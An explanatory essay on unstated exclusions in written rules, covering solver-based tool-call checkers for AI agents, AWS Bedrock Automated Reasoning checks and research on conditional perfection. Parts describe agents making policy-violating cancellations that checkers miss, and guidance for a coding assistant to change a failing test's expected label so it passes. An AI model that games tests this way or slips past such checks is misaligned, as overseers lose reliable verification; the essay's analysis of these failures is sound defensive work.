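# Unstated exclusions in written rules, and what formal encodings of those rules permit

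## From a written rule to a formal one

A formal encoding restates a written rule in a logical or policy language so that a program can evaluate it. Companies build these encodings when they want software to decide whether an action complies with a policy. People who write rules often state when an action is allowed and leave readers to infer when it is not. A word-for-word translation into logic keeps the stated permissions but can lose the exclusions that readers would have inferred.

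An airline's cancellation rule shows how. Under it, a customer may cancel a booking if any one of these conditions holds:

- the customer made the booking within the last 24 hours (*w*)
- the airline cancelled the flight (*a*)
- the booking is in business class (*b*)
- the customer has travel insurance that covers the reason for cancelling (*i*)

The letter *c* stands for "cancellation is allowed". Each of the four conditions is a ground, meaning a condition under which the rule permits the action.

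The rule is a simplified version of one in *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a public test for customer-service agents. In the airline part of the test, a language model plays the airline's agent, talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database of 2,000 reservations. The simplified rule leaves out one condition, which requires the agent to hand the conversation to a human if the customer has already flown any part of the trip.

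Suppose a customer booked an economy seat three weeks ago, has no insurance, and wants to cancel because her plans have changed. The flight is running as scheduled. Most people who read the four grounds will conclude that she cannot cancel, but no sentence in the rule states this. Hers is one of the remaining cases, those in which none of the stated grounds holds. Four yes-or-no grounds can combine in sixteen ways, and the remaining cases all fall under the one combination in which every ground is false, though that combination could easily cover most of an airline's bookings.

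### If, only if, and if and only if

Logicians write "if *w* then *c*" as *w* → *c* and call it an implication. Its truth depends only on whether *w* and *c* are true, so four rows cover every possibility. The last two columns give the related statements "*c* only if *w*" and "*c* if and only if *w*".

| *w*: booked within 24 hours | *c*: cancellation allowed | *w* → *c* ("*c* if *w*") | *c* → *w* ("*c* only if *w*") | *w* ↔ *c* ("*c* if and only if *w*") |
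|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | **false** | true | **false** |
| false | true | true | **false** | **false** |
| false | false | true | true | true |

The third column surprises many people at first. The implication can be read as the promise "if you booked within 24 hours, you may cancel". The airline breaks that promise only by refusing a customer who booked within 24 hours. If she booked three weeks ago, the airline keeps the promise whether it refuses or agrees. So *w* → *c* is true whenever *w* is false, whatever *c* is, and it doesn't determine whether she may cancel the three-week-old booking.

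"If" gives a sufficient condition, so booking within 24 hours is enough for cancellation to be allowed. "Only if" gives a necessary condition, without which the result cannot hold. "If and only if" gives a condition that is both sufficient and necessary, so *c* has the same truth value as the condition in every row.

With all four grounds in place, the literal reading of the airline's rule is

(*w* ∨ *a* ∨ *b* ∨ *i*) → *c*

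where ∨ means "or". The half that readers supply for themselves is

*c* → (*w* ∨ *a* ∨ *b* ∨ *i*)

or, equivalently, with ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and",

(¬*w* ∧ ¬*a* ∧ ¬*b* ∧ ¬*i*) → ¬*c*

This means that if none of the grounds holds, cancellation is not allowed. The "only if" has to apply to the whole list. If it applied to the first ground alone, as *c* → *w*, a business-class customer could not cancel on the second day, although the airline plainly permits this.

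Small changes of wording move a rule from one of these forms to another, and the airline policy has gone through several. The 2025 version lists the grounds after the words "flight can be cancelled if any of the following is true", which is a plain "if". The test's predecessor, *τ-bench* (2024), had a clumsier paragraph. It allowed any cancellation within 24 hours or after the airline cancelled the flight. Otherwise, economy and basic economy customers could cancel "only if" they had bought insurance and met its condition, while business customers always could. The test has only these three cabin classes, so the old paragraph does exclude the remaining cases, even on the most literal reading. But "only if", taken literally, makes insurance necessary for economy customers without making it sufficient, so nothing in the paragraph guarantees them a cancellation when their insurance covers the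 reason. Human readers infer that permission, just as they infer the exclusion that a plain "if" leaves unstated.

*Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) gives a third version of the rule, in an optimised set of instructions for the same airline task. In this version, a reservation can be cancelled "if and only if" at least one of the four grounds holds and the customer has not flown any part of the trip. This wording repairs the rule's logical form by closing the list of grounds. But the rewrite also changes the insurance ground, which now requires only that an economy customer bought insurance, not that the insurance covers her reason for cancelling.

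Barres and colleagues almost certainly meant the four grounds for cancellation in their 2025 policy to be the only ones. They warn that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules and that the agent must make sure the rules apply before cancelling, which would have little point if any other reason were acceptable. But a program that reads only the cancellation list misses this warning, and the rest of the document could mislead a very literal reader because it explicitly closes other lists. A retail agent may change the address, payment method or product options of a pending order "but nothing else", and the airline agent may not offer compensation for any reason outside the listed ones. The cancellation list has no such phrase. The policy also instructs the agent to deny requests "that are against this policy", but this doesn't settle whether cancelling on a fifth ground is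 against the policy.

Rules for agents state obligations, prohibitions and permissions, and the airline policy has all three. The agent must obtain the customer's explicit "yes" before changing a booking (an obligation), must not change the number of passengers (a prohibition), and may cancel a business-class booking (a permission). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives the traditional definitions of these notions in terms of one another. If OB *p* means "it is obligatory that *p*", then *p* is permissible when its opposite is not obligatory, ¬OB¬*p*, and impermissible when its opposite is obligatory, OB¬*p*. These last two formulas negate each other, so on this scheme an action is either permitted or prohibited and never both. The airline example therefore needs only the single letter *c*, which is true when cancellation is permitted and false when it is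 prohibited.

The scheme does not supply the value of *c*, though. If an author lists only permissions, *c* remains open in all other cases unless a closure rule (a general rule that settles whatever the specific rules leave open) determines it.

### What a solver does

A solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. One widely used solver is Z3, and Microsoft's *Basic Commands*, a guide to it, describes the routine. The user declares some unknowns, asserts formulas about them, and asks for a check. If some assignment of values makes every formula true, the set is satisfiable and Z3 returns "sat". If no assignment does, it returns "unsat". Z3 can also return "unknown" when it cannot determine the answer. Here is a short script for the first ground:

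```
(declare-const w Bool)
(declare-const c Bool)
(assert (=> w c))
(assert w)
(assert (not c))
(check-sat)
```

The third line is the rule *w* → *c*. The next two describe a customer who booked within 24 hours and whom the airline refuses. The first two assertions together force *c* to be true and the last requires it to be false, so Z3 returns "unsat". Without the line `(assert w)`, Z3 returns "sat", because the remaining formulas are all true if *w* and *c* are both false. After a "sat", the user can ask Z3 to print an assignment that makes the formulas true. Unknowns can also be numbers, so an encoding can store a booking's age in hours and compare it with 24.

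A "sat" result means only that at least one assignment satisfies the formulas. There may be many others, and they may differ on what the user cares about.

### Why AI agents need a check from outside

An AI agent in this setting is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can call to look up or change records. The usual way to make an agent follow a company's rules is to put the policy document into its prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* that commercial policy documents can already reach about 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They also tested artificial policies and found that nested conditions did the most to make a policy hard to follow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, succeeded on 84% of requests when the policy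 had three tasks and one level of if-then-else, and on none when it had twelve tasks and three levels. Newer models do much better, but even a high success rate doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow the policy with the next customer.

An agent's mistake matters less if the tools catch it, and some do. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) contrasts two tools from the same family of tests. The retail cancellation tool checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid, so a forbidden call produces an error and changes nothing. The airline tool may check only that the reservation exists before marking it as cancelled. If the policy forbids that cancellation, the record still changes without an error, and the agent may tell the customer that nothing went wrong.

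When Reddy and colleagues ran the airline test with a small model, GPT-4o mini, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error. That figure covers every kind of wrong record, so it overstates how often forbidden cancellations occurred. They then added four small checks that ran before any change to the database, and the share of successful attempts rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Almost all of the gain came from the check that blocked ineligible cancellations. A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, still triggered the checks in 43 of 250 attempts.

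Checks of this kind are tool-call checkers: programs that sit between the call an agent proposes and its execution, and that either let the call through or block it. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, describe one from IBM Research that compiles a policy document into guard code ahead of time and runs the code when the agent uses a tool. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, use a solver instead. For a cancellation, their checker works like this:

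1. The agent proposes to call the cancellation tool, and the checker intercepts the call.
2. The checker looks up which facts the policy needs for this tool (when the customer booked, in which cabin, and so on) and which statement the solver must test, here *c*.
3. A language model extracts those facts from the conversation and the proposed call. The checker adds them to the formal encoding of the policy, which a person has prepared and reviewed beforehand.
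4. The checker also asserts *c* and asks Z3 whether everything can be true together.
5. On "sat", the tool runs. On "unsat", the checker blocks the call and sends the agent the clashing formulas as an explanation. The agent may revise its plan up to three times before control returns to the customer.

The third step can fail if the model misreads the conversation. An encoding that is too weak is a different problem, because it would lead to wrong answers even if every fact were correct.

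In a checker written as ordinary code, a function that returns the value of "*w* or *a* or *b* or *i*" gives "false" whenever none of the four is true, even if the programmer never considered those cases. Logical formulas have no such default. If they leave *c* open, what happens to the customer with the three-week-old economy booking depends on how the checker treats an open question.

So anyone who turns a rule into a formal encoding needs to find out which of the remaining cases the rule's author meant to exclude, and what in the encoding excludes them. Winston and colleagues tried one encoding of the airline policy in which nothing excluded cancellations after the first 24 hours, so the solver allowed them.

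## How a solver permits what a rule meant to forbid

Winston and colleagues write their policies in SMT-LIB, the standard input language for solvers such as Z3. A language model, guided by a person, helps translate the policies into formulas that relate a tool's arguments to facts the agent can observe. The airline encoding that let late cancellations through was under-constrained, meaning it allowed situations the author wanted to exclude. Winston and colleagues name implicit negation and exclusivity as a cause of such encodings. "You may cancel within 24 hours" implies that you may not cancel later, and a list of four grounds implies that there is no fifth.

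A missing prohibition is hard to spot in review because the formula agrees with the written sentence. Careful checking does find some gaps. *Soteria* (2026) is a later system that enforces the same airline policy. Its developers spent a few hours formalising the policy, mostly reading it and checking the generated output, and during their audit they corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones.

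### A request at 30 hours

Suppose for simplicity that the airline has only the 24-hour ground. A customer who booked 30 hours ago asks to cancel, and the agent proposes a call to the cancellation tool. The checker then gives Z3 this script:

```
(declare-const hours Int)
(declare-const c Bool)
(assert (=> (<= hours 24) c))   ; the rule as written
(assert (= hours 30))           ; the extracted fact
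(assert c)                      ; cancellation is allowed
(check-sat)                     ; result: sat
```

The fact fixes *hours* at 30, so the condition "at most 24" is false and the rule holds whether *c* is true or false. Setting *c* to true also satisfies the last assertion, so Z3 returns "sat" and the checker runs the tool.

One more line changes the result:

```
(assert (=> (not (<= hours 24)) (not c)))
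```

Now 30 hours forces *c* to be false, but the script also asserts *c*. No values can satisfy both, so Z3 returns "unsat" and the checker blocks the call.

The looser script's defect extends beyond one customer. If every rule about *c* has the form "if such-and-such, then *c*", setting *c* to true satisfies all of them at once. No fact about any customer can produce "unsat", so these rules can never cause the checker to block a cancellation. Extracting facts and running the solver each time therefore has no effect on the outcome.

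With all four grounds back in place, the added line has to mention every one of them:

```
(assert (=> (not (or w a b i)) (not c)))
```

An author who instead adds a separate exclusion for the 24-hour ground creates a contradiction. For a business-class customer at 30 hours, the business-class rule makes *c* true and the new exclusion makes it false. Z3 then returns "unsat", and the checker blocks a cancellation that the policy allows. The safe version of this step, which logicians call completion, combines all the "if" rules for a conclusion into a single "if and only if".

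### Results with the checker

Winston and colleagues tested their checker on TauBench, the family of customer-service tests that the airline policy comes from. Agents using the checker violated the policy less often and maintained their overall accuracy on the tasks.

These results support having some check between the agent and its tools. They don't measure the effect of a missing prohibition, because no run compares encodings with and without one. Some of the remaining invalid calls may have passed because the encoding didn't forbid them. Others may have passed because the model extracted a wrong fact, or because the call broke no rule but was wrong for that customer. The loss of correct calls is just as hard to attribute, because an overly strict formula or a misread date could cause it.

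The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. The same agents would attempt the same tasks twice, once with the grounds alone and once with the exclusion added. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) already provides most of the setup. In the newer version of the airline test, it adds a gate that checks each record-changing call against compiled rules and the current database. It also uses paired random seeds so that each arm of the experiment faces matching conditions. Reading facts from the database removes at least some of the errors a model makes when it extracts them from a conversation, which would make the effect of the encoding easier to isolate.

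### Asking whether permission follows

The 30-hour script passes a consistency test, which permits an action if the rules do not contradict its being allowed. Write *P* for the rules, *F* for the facts of the case and *c* for permission. The checker permits the call if

*P* ∧ *F* ∧ *c* is satisfiable.

An entailment test permits an action only if the rules and facts logically imply that it is allowed. Solvers look for satisfying values and don't test implication directly, so the usual method is to assert the opposite and see whether it is impossible. The checker permits the call if

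*P* ∧ *F* ∧ ¬*c* is unsatisfiable.

In the script, this means replacing `(assert c)` with `(assert (not c))` and permitting the call on "unsat". With the original one-way rule and a booking 30 hours old, Z3 can set *c* to false without violating any assertion. It therefore returns "sat", and the checker blocks the late cancellation even though the encoding of the rule is no stronger than before.

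A "sat" result therefore can't be interpreted without knowing what the checker asserted. *VeriTool*, an open-source package for checking tool calls with Z3, permits on "unsat" and blocks on "sat", the reverse of the convention in Winston and colleagues' checker. This makes sense if the solver is searching for a way the call could break the policy.

The two tests can disagree in two situations:

| What the rules and facts do | Solver's result with *c* | Solver's result with ¬*c* | Consistency test | Entailment test |
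|---|---|---|---|---|
| imply *c* | sat | unsat | permits | permits |
| imply ¬*c* | unsat | sat | blocks | blocks |
| leave *c* open | sat | sat | **permits** | **blocks** |
| contradict each other | unsat | unsat | **blocks** | **permits** |

The last row follows from classical logic, in which contradictory premises imply everything. If the rules for the business-class customer contradict each other, the entailment test permits her cancellation, but it would permit any other action in her case too. A checker that uses entailment should first confirm that the rules and facts are consistent without *c*.

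The row for open cases matters more in practice. Entailment is the safer test for the cancellation list, but it blocks every call when a policy contains only prohibitions, such as "if the customer has flown any part of the trip, the agent may not cancel". Setting *c* to false satisfies every rule of this form, so the rules never imply *c*. An author who writes only that the agent must not change the number of passengers presumably expects that the agent can still correct a misspelled name. The entailment test blocks that correction unless another rule permits it.

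Each test has its own closure rule. The consistency test permits whatever no rule prohibits, while the entailment test prohibits anything the rules don't explicitly permit, which designers of access-control systems call default deny. Neither closure rule appears among the formulas, so someone who reviews only the encoding won't find it. Which one applies depends on which line the programmer asserts and how the program treats the answer.

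Neither test suits the whole of a policy document that mixes lists of permissions with lists of prohibitions, as the airline's does. The author can avoid this problem by writing the exclusions into the encoding. Once the formulas determine *c* for every combination of facts, without contradiction, both tests give the same decision.

Under a consistency test, adding a missing exclusion to the encoding reliably blocks the forbidden call only if the checker has all the facts. Suppose the encoding includes the exclusion for late cancellations, but the language model fails to extract the booking's age. The script then has no line fixing *hours*, so when Z3 checks whether *c* is consistent with the rules, it can set *hours* to 10 and return "sat". The consistency test lets the call through, while the entailment test blocks it because permission does not follow for every possible age. A consistency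 test thus resolves both missing facts and missing rules in the agent's favour, and a tighter encoding fixes only the missing rules.

### Open cases in Amazon Bedrock

A checker can also run both queries and report an open case as open. Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon's AI platform Bedrock, compare a chatbot's answers with a company policy and have a separate verdict for open cases. Amazon's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains that several language models first translate the question and answer into values for the policy's variables, separating premises, such as how long an employee has worked, from claims, such as "you are eligible". A solver then compares the claims with the rules.

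The verdicts on the logic match the four rows of the table above:

- VALID: the premises and rules imply the claim. AWS's *CreateAutomatedReasoningPolicyTestCase*, a reference page for programmers, adds that the claim then cannot be false.
- INVALID: the claim contradicts the rules.
- SATISFIABLE: the claim could be true or false, depending on further assumptions.
- IMPOSSIBLE: the premises contradict each other or the rules conflict.

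Three more verdicts cover inputs that the service cannot process properly, for instance because the translating models disagree about what the text means.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* calls the if-then format the single most important pattern for writing rules. Its main example is a rule on parental leave:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)
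```

This one-way rule makes full-time work and more than 12 months' service sufficient for leave, and it has no consequence for anyone else. Suppose the chatbot tells a part-time employee with two years' service that she is eligible for parental leave. She doesn't meet the rule's condition, so the rule holds whether she is eligible or not, and the claim is SATISFIABLE. The claim that she is not eligible would also be SATISFIABLE.

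To exclude her, the author has to add the other half:

```
(=> (not (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)))
    (not eligibleForParentalLeave))
```

Applying AWS's definitions to a few cases gives these verdicts:

| Employee | Chatbot's answer | One-way rule alone | With the exclusion added |
|---|---|---|---|
| full-time, 18 months | eligible | VALID | VALID |
| full-time, 3 months | eligible | SATISFIABLE | INVALID |
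| part-time, 24 months | eligible | SATISFIABLE | INVALID |
| part-time, 24 months | not eligible | SATISFIABLE | VALID |

AWS's *Prove It, Part 2* explains that the checks report findings without blocking the response, and that after a SATISFIABLE verdict the customer's application determines whether to serve the response, rewrite it or ask for clarification. An application that serves SATISFIABLE answers applies the consistency test, and one that serves only VALID answers applies the entailment test, so the closure rule is now set in the developer's code. A separate product controls what agents do, and it refuses any tool call that no policy permits.

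AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* says that a SATISFIABLE verdict typically means the answer is not wrong but leaves out some requirement. It does not treat the verdict as a warning about the rules. The service supplies one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, and the developer compares them to find the missing condition. This works well if the chatbot told a full-time employee that she is eligible without establishing how long she has worked. One scenario might have her at 18 months and the other at 3, and asking her how long she has worked would determine whether she is eligible.

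Comparing the scenarios doesn't help with the part-time employee with two years' service. Both facts are already fixed, so the scenarios can differ only in whether she is eligible. Asking her more questions won't help either, because the policy is missing a rule. The result is SATISFIABLE both when an answer is incomplete and when the policy has a gap, so a developer who has mostly seen incomplete answers could easily mistake a gap for another incomplete answer. AWS's *Agent Skills for Automated Reasoning policies in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) warns that reading SATISFIABLE as a failure leads people to change rules that were correct. That is sound advice when the conversation lacks a fact, but it is poor advice here because the policy lacks an exclusion.

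High accuracy on VALID verdicts doesn't rule the problem out. In a benchmark that AWS cites, more than 99% of the answers that the checks marked VALID were correct. But leaving out an exclusion turns verdicts that should be INVALID into SATISFIABLE. It doesn't produce false VALID verdicts, since removing a rule can never make a new claim follow from the rest.

### AWS's advice on exclusions

The best-practices page shows how to write if-then rules, set numerical limits and handle exceptions, but it contains no advice to state the converse of a permission. AWS comes close in *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, which offers a prompt for having a language model rewrite a document as if-then rules, including negations "when relevant". The prompt's worked example turns a sentence about students who complete all assignments and attend at least 80% of classes into a single rule that they will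 pass. It includes no rule for students who fall short, so a model that follows the example will probably leave out such rules too.

Some of the documentation is written as if a rule that grants something to one group denies it to everyone else. In an older AWS page, *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the example policy grants parental leave to employees with at least a year of service. A chatbot tells an employee with three months' service that she qualifies, and AWS gives the verdict as INVALID because three months doesn't meet the requirement. Most people would agree, but the solver returns SATISFIABLE if the policy's author encodes the rule in the recommended if-then form.

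AWS's *Address failed Automated Reasoning policy tests* describes a rule that "only allows full-time employees" to take a leave of absence, but suggests entering it as "If an employee isFullTime, then they are allowed to take leave of absence". Without "only", the suggested rule no longer excludes other employees. In a sample test on AWS's current testing page, a part-time employee asks about the same kind of leave, the chatbot answers that only full-time employees are eligible, and the expected verdict is VALID. That test would fail with the suggested rule alone.

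AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the clearest advice to write an exclusion, where it discusses a test that returns VALID when the author expected INVALID. In the example, every full-time employee qualifies for parental leave, although the author meant to require a year's service first. AWS suggests adding a rule that full-time employees with 12 months of service or less are not eligible. Adding this rule alone can't produce INVALID, because a VALID verdict means that existing rules already imply eligibility. A new rule that denies eligibility contradicts them, and the verdict becomes IMPOSSIBLE.

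The page's second remedy is to narrow the existing rule to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service. That change alone gives SATISFIABLE, because the policy no longer covers anyone with less service. The author has to apply both remedies to get INVALID. An unstated exclusion usually shows up as a test that returns SATISFIABLE when the author expected INVALID, and the page has no entry for that case.

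Following the same page's advice can also lead an author to delete an exclusion. In one of its examples, a rule that full-time employees are eligible for leave conflicts with a rule that anyone with six months' service or less is not. AWS recommends merging them into one rule that full-time employees with more than six months' service are eligible. This resolves the conflict but removes the only rule that prohibited leave for new employees. A claim that a part-time employee with three months' service is eligible was INVALID before the merge and is SATISFIABLE after it.

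In June 2026 AWS automated part of this repair work. The system now identifies which changes a policy needs to pass the customer's own tests, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* covers unexpected SATISFIABLE results, which the troubleshooting page omits, and attributes them to a missing or overly permissive rule.

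In the AWS walkthrough, the chatbot has declared a part-time employee with eight months' service eligible for leave. The policy returns VALID because one rule grants leave after six months and no rule excludes part-timers. The system deletes the six-month rule and adds one that makes part-time employees ineligible, and all four saved tests pass. But the deleted rule also granted leave to full-time employees. Unless another rule covers them, the policy now returns only SATISFIABLE for a correct "yes" to a full-time employee with eight months' service. AWS warns that the process aims to make tests pass and can make a rule diverge from the source document. It advises checking, after accepting a change, whether the policy's score for accuracy to that document has dropped.

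Authors can also make a failing test pass by changing the test. AWS's *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* includes instructions for Kiro, a coding assistant that helps maintain policies. If a test expects VALID and gets SATISFIABLE, the instructions say that the expected label is probably wrong and should be changed. Suppose a test has a chatbot correctly tell a part-time employee that she cannot take parental leave. Changing the label makes the test pass, but the policy still contains nothing that excludes her.

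## Why readers supply the missing half of a rule

Under AWS's example rule, full-time employees with more than a year's service qualify for parental leave, and most readers will conclude that part-time employees do not. Linguists call this step, reading "if" as "if and only if", conditional perfection. Michael Geis and Arnold Zwicky described it in 1971 with the sentence "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you five dollars". A hearer will normally conclude that not mowing the lawn earns nothing. *Conditional Strengthening* (von Fintel, 2001) recounts that Geis and Zwicky saw the same tendency in threats ("If you disturb me tonight, I won't let you go to the movies tomorrow") and in statements of fact ("If you heat iron in a fire, it turns red").

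Given "if *p*, then *q*", inferring "not *q*" from "not *p*" is a logical fallacy called denying the antecedent. But people who make this inference from a written rule usually arrive at what its author meant.

### What speakers convey without saying it

The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the word "implicature" for something a speaker means or suggests beyond what she says. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb about Paul's party and she answers that she has to work. Alan infers that she isn't going. If she does have to work but knows she is going anyway, she may have misled him, but she hasn't lied. Similarly, an airline that publishes four grounds for cancelling but quietly accepts a fifth may mislead its customers, even though every sentence it published is true.

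Many implicatures depend on what the speaker left out. Von Fintel quotes John Stuart Mill's 1867 explanation of the reasoning. If I tell you I saw some of your children today, you will probably infer that I didn't see them all, because I would have mentioned it if I had. Strictly, you can infer from my words only that I don't believe I saw them all. To conclude that I didn't, you also have to assume that I know how many I saw.

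Grice's test for an implicature is whether the speaker can cancel it without contradiction. "You may cancel within 24 hours of booking" suggests that you can't cancel later, but the rule can add "and you may also cancel if the airline cancels the flight" without contradicting itself. If the rule said "only within 24 hours", the addition would contradict it. *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection* (Cariani and Rips, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a parent offers a child five dollars for tidying a bedroom and then five dollars for mowing the lawn. Having heard the first offer, the child won't take the second to mean that mowing is the only way to earn the money.

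A reader who saw only the 24-hour ground in the airline's list would infer that nobody else may cancel. Each further ground narrows that inference, and a clause ten pages later could narrow it more. Someone who encodes the policy one sentence at a time therefore can't tell from any one sentence alone which cases it excludes.

### Deriving "only if" from "if"

To apply Mill's reasoning to a conditional, the hearer needs a stronger statement that the speaker could have made and didn't. The obvious candidate, "if and only if", gives the wrong result. A hearer who noticed that the speaker had avoided it would conclude that the speaker believes it to be false, and so that there must be some other way to get the five dollars, whereas people infer that there is no other way.

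Laurence Horn suggested comparing the conditional with "I'll give you five dollars no matter what". Because the speaker didn't say that, listeners infer that the money depends on something. Von Fintel accepts this inference but points out that it is much weaker than "only if". Suppose an aunt promises a C-average student five dollars for a B on the next history test. Nobody thinks the student has to avoid getting an A. The aunt has conveyed only that another C earns nothing. Applied to the airline's rule, Horn's comparison shows that some bookings can't be cancelled, but not which ones. An encoding with only that information still wouldn't let a solver block the customer with the three-week-old economy booking.

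The derivation that does reach "only if" starts from a sign on a bus. In an example by Benoît de Cornulier (1983), the sign permits people to take a seat if they are disabled or older than 70. Cornulier suggested that "if" keeps its ordinary, one-way meaning here, and that passengers assume the sign would have listed any other qualifying condition. Von Fintel worked this idea out in detail. For an airline whose only ground is *w*, booking within the last 24 hours, the steps are:

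1. The airline states "if *w*, you may cancel".
2. For any other condition *r*, it could have stated "if *w* or *r*, you may cancel". This is stronger, because it implies the original statement and adds to it.
3. The customer takes the rule as a complete answer to the question "when may I cancel?". If *r* were also sufficient, a complete answer would have included it.
4. The airline left *r* out, so it doesn't believe that *r* is sufficient.
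5. The airline knows its own policy, so *r* really is not sufficient.
6. The same reasoning works for every *r*, including one that describes a single case in full: an economy seat, booked three weeks ago, no insurance, the flight running as scheduled. If all of that together isn't sufficient, this customer may not cancel.

Since *r* can describe any case outside the first 24 hours, the customer concludes that cancelling is not allowed outside that period (¬*w* → ¬*c*). When the rule lists all four grounds, the same steps exclude every case not on the list. The last step assumes that *r* can be as specific as the hearer likes. Cariani and Rips prefer to assume instead that, for any relevant *r*, either "if *r*, you may cancel" or "if *r*, you may not cancel" is true.

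The third step is the most likely to fail, because it depends on which question the conditional answers. People normally treat an answer as complete, so someone who asks what Sandy had for lunch and hears "a tossed salad" assumes that Sandy ate nothing else. But a person who asks where to buy Italian newspapers needs only one shop, so the answer need not list them all. Mowing the lawn could likewise be the first of several suggestions in reply to "How can I earn five dollars?", a point von Fintel takes from a 1972 note by Lilje. If the child asks "Will you give me $5 if I mow the lawn for you?", the answer "sure" confirms that mowing is enough without ruling out other ways to earn the money.

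On an airline's help page, "Yes, you can cancel if you're in business class" is a good answer to a business-class customer's question, and it implies nothing about economy. If someone pastes the same sentence into a policy document under the heading "Cancellations", readers will probably infer that economy customers can't cancel.

The question a rule answers also limits what readers take it to exclude. In von Fintel's example, someone is asked whether a call tonight would be upsetting and answers, "I will be upset if you call me after midnight". The caller can infer that the hour won't be a problem before midnight, but could still upset the person by being rude at nine. If "within 24 hours" answers the question "how late can I cancel?", it rules out cancelling after a change of mind at 30 hours, but leaves open what happens if the airline cancels the flight.

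### Experiments on when people infer it

If von Fintel is right, people should perfect a conditional more often when it answers a question about its condition. Farr (2011) reported evidence for this in *Focus Influences the Presence of Conditional Perfection*. In one of Farr's stories, a market trader sells eels and pike for 2.50 euros each. An employee who has forgotten the prices asks a colleague, who replies "If you sell an eel, you get 2.50 euros". Participants were more likely to call this answer sufficient after "What happens if I sell an eel?" than after "When do I get 2.50 euros?". Cariani and Rips object that participants already knew about the pike, so they may have called the answer insufficient because it left out the pike, without reading it as "only if you sell an eel".

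Cariani and Rips ran seven experiments, each with 32 or 33 students. In a typical item, John has taken a test and Mary says "If John understood Chapter 5, then John did well on the test". The students then learned, for example, that John did well, and had to decide whether Mary's statement implied that he understood Chapter 5. It implies this only if they read her "if" as "if and only if". In most of the experiments, Mary was answering either a request for every way John might have done well or a question about what would follow if he understood Chapter 5.

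The question made little difference, even when the story added that Mary knew all the ways and was willing to share them. A clear effect appeared only when Mary herself added that this was "the ONLY way" or introduced her answer with "Here are ALL of them". In a follow-up, students judged on just 14.5% of trials that her bare conditional had mentioned all the ways. Even so, when Mary was answering whether John did well in the first experiment, students accepted the inferences that depend on an "if and only if" reading on roughly half the trials, but no more often than when nobody had asked her anything.

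Evcen, Bale and Barner got much clearer effects with a simpler set-up in *Conditional inference and access to alternatives*. Participants watched videos in which Mary pressed coloured buttons that played animal sounds only she could hear. Someone asked her a question, and she always answered "If you press the blue button, it will play a dog barking". Participants then answered "yes", "no" or "can't tell" when asked whether the orange button also played a dog barking. "No" indicates the "only if" reading and "can't tell" the literal one. The first three rows below come from an experiment with 98 people and the last two from another with 72. The percentages leave out the few "yes" answers.

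| Question to Mary | Buttons she had listened to | "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these buttons will play a dog sound? | all three | 65% |
| What will happen if I press the blue button? | all three | 22% |
| What will happen if I press the buttons? | all three | 29% |
| Which of these buttons will play a dog sound? | all three | 72% |
| Which of these buttons will play a dog sound? | two, not the orange one | 21% |

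The last two rows test the fifth step of the derivation. When Mary hadn't listened to the orange button, most people stopped inferring anything from her silence about it. In a further experiment, 55 people saw her answer a question about triangles and squares with "the blue square". Because this answer was more specific than the question required, they excluded the red square 84% of the time.

It isn't settled why the two teams got such different results. One possible explanation is that there are only three buttons, whereas John could have done well on the test by cheating or guessing luckily, which makes Mary's answer harder to take as complete. Cariani and Rips found some evidence against this. In their first experiment, stories that named the alternatives (one of two fertilisers, for instance) produced no more "if and only if" readings than open-ended ones, though that comparison wasn't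 part of the original design. The wording of the task may also matter, since asking what a statement implies could encourage people to be more literal than asking about a button does.

A cancellation policy is like the button experiment because its writer knows when readers may cancel, and they want to find out. It is also like the story about John because nobody can list every possible ground for cancelling in advance. Even in the experiment, with only three buttons and a fully informed speaker, about a third of the counted answers were "can't tell".

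### Why permissions invite the inference

Boukendour (2025) argues in *Discourse conditions for conditional perfection* that the question being answered matters less than what the speaker is doing. On this account, hearers perfect a conditional (read "if" as "only if") when they expect a full list of conditions and believe the speaker can give one. Promises and threats meet both requirements, because the speaker controls the outcome and the hearer needs to know the terms. Factual statements only sometimes do. A commuter who remarks that the trains will be cancelled if it snows isn't listing every possible cause, but a railway's chief executive who gives the same answer to a senator may well be. Advice rarely meets the requirements, which is why "If you run often, you'll improve your cardiovascular health" doesn't rule out swimming.

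To show that the question a conditional answers isn't decisive, Boukendour gave 14 English speakers a short dialogue. Al asks why he should make Bo coffee, and Bo answers, "If you make me coffee, I'll give you a cookie." Al doesn't make the coffee. Eleven of the 14 said Bo didn't give him a cookie and three didn't know, although Al hadn't asked for all the ways to get one. The test was small and informal, and it doesn't distinguish the "only if" reading from the weaker inference that Bo wouldn't give Al a cookie for nothing. Both lead to the answer "no", because the story mentions no other favour Al might have done for Bo.

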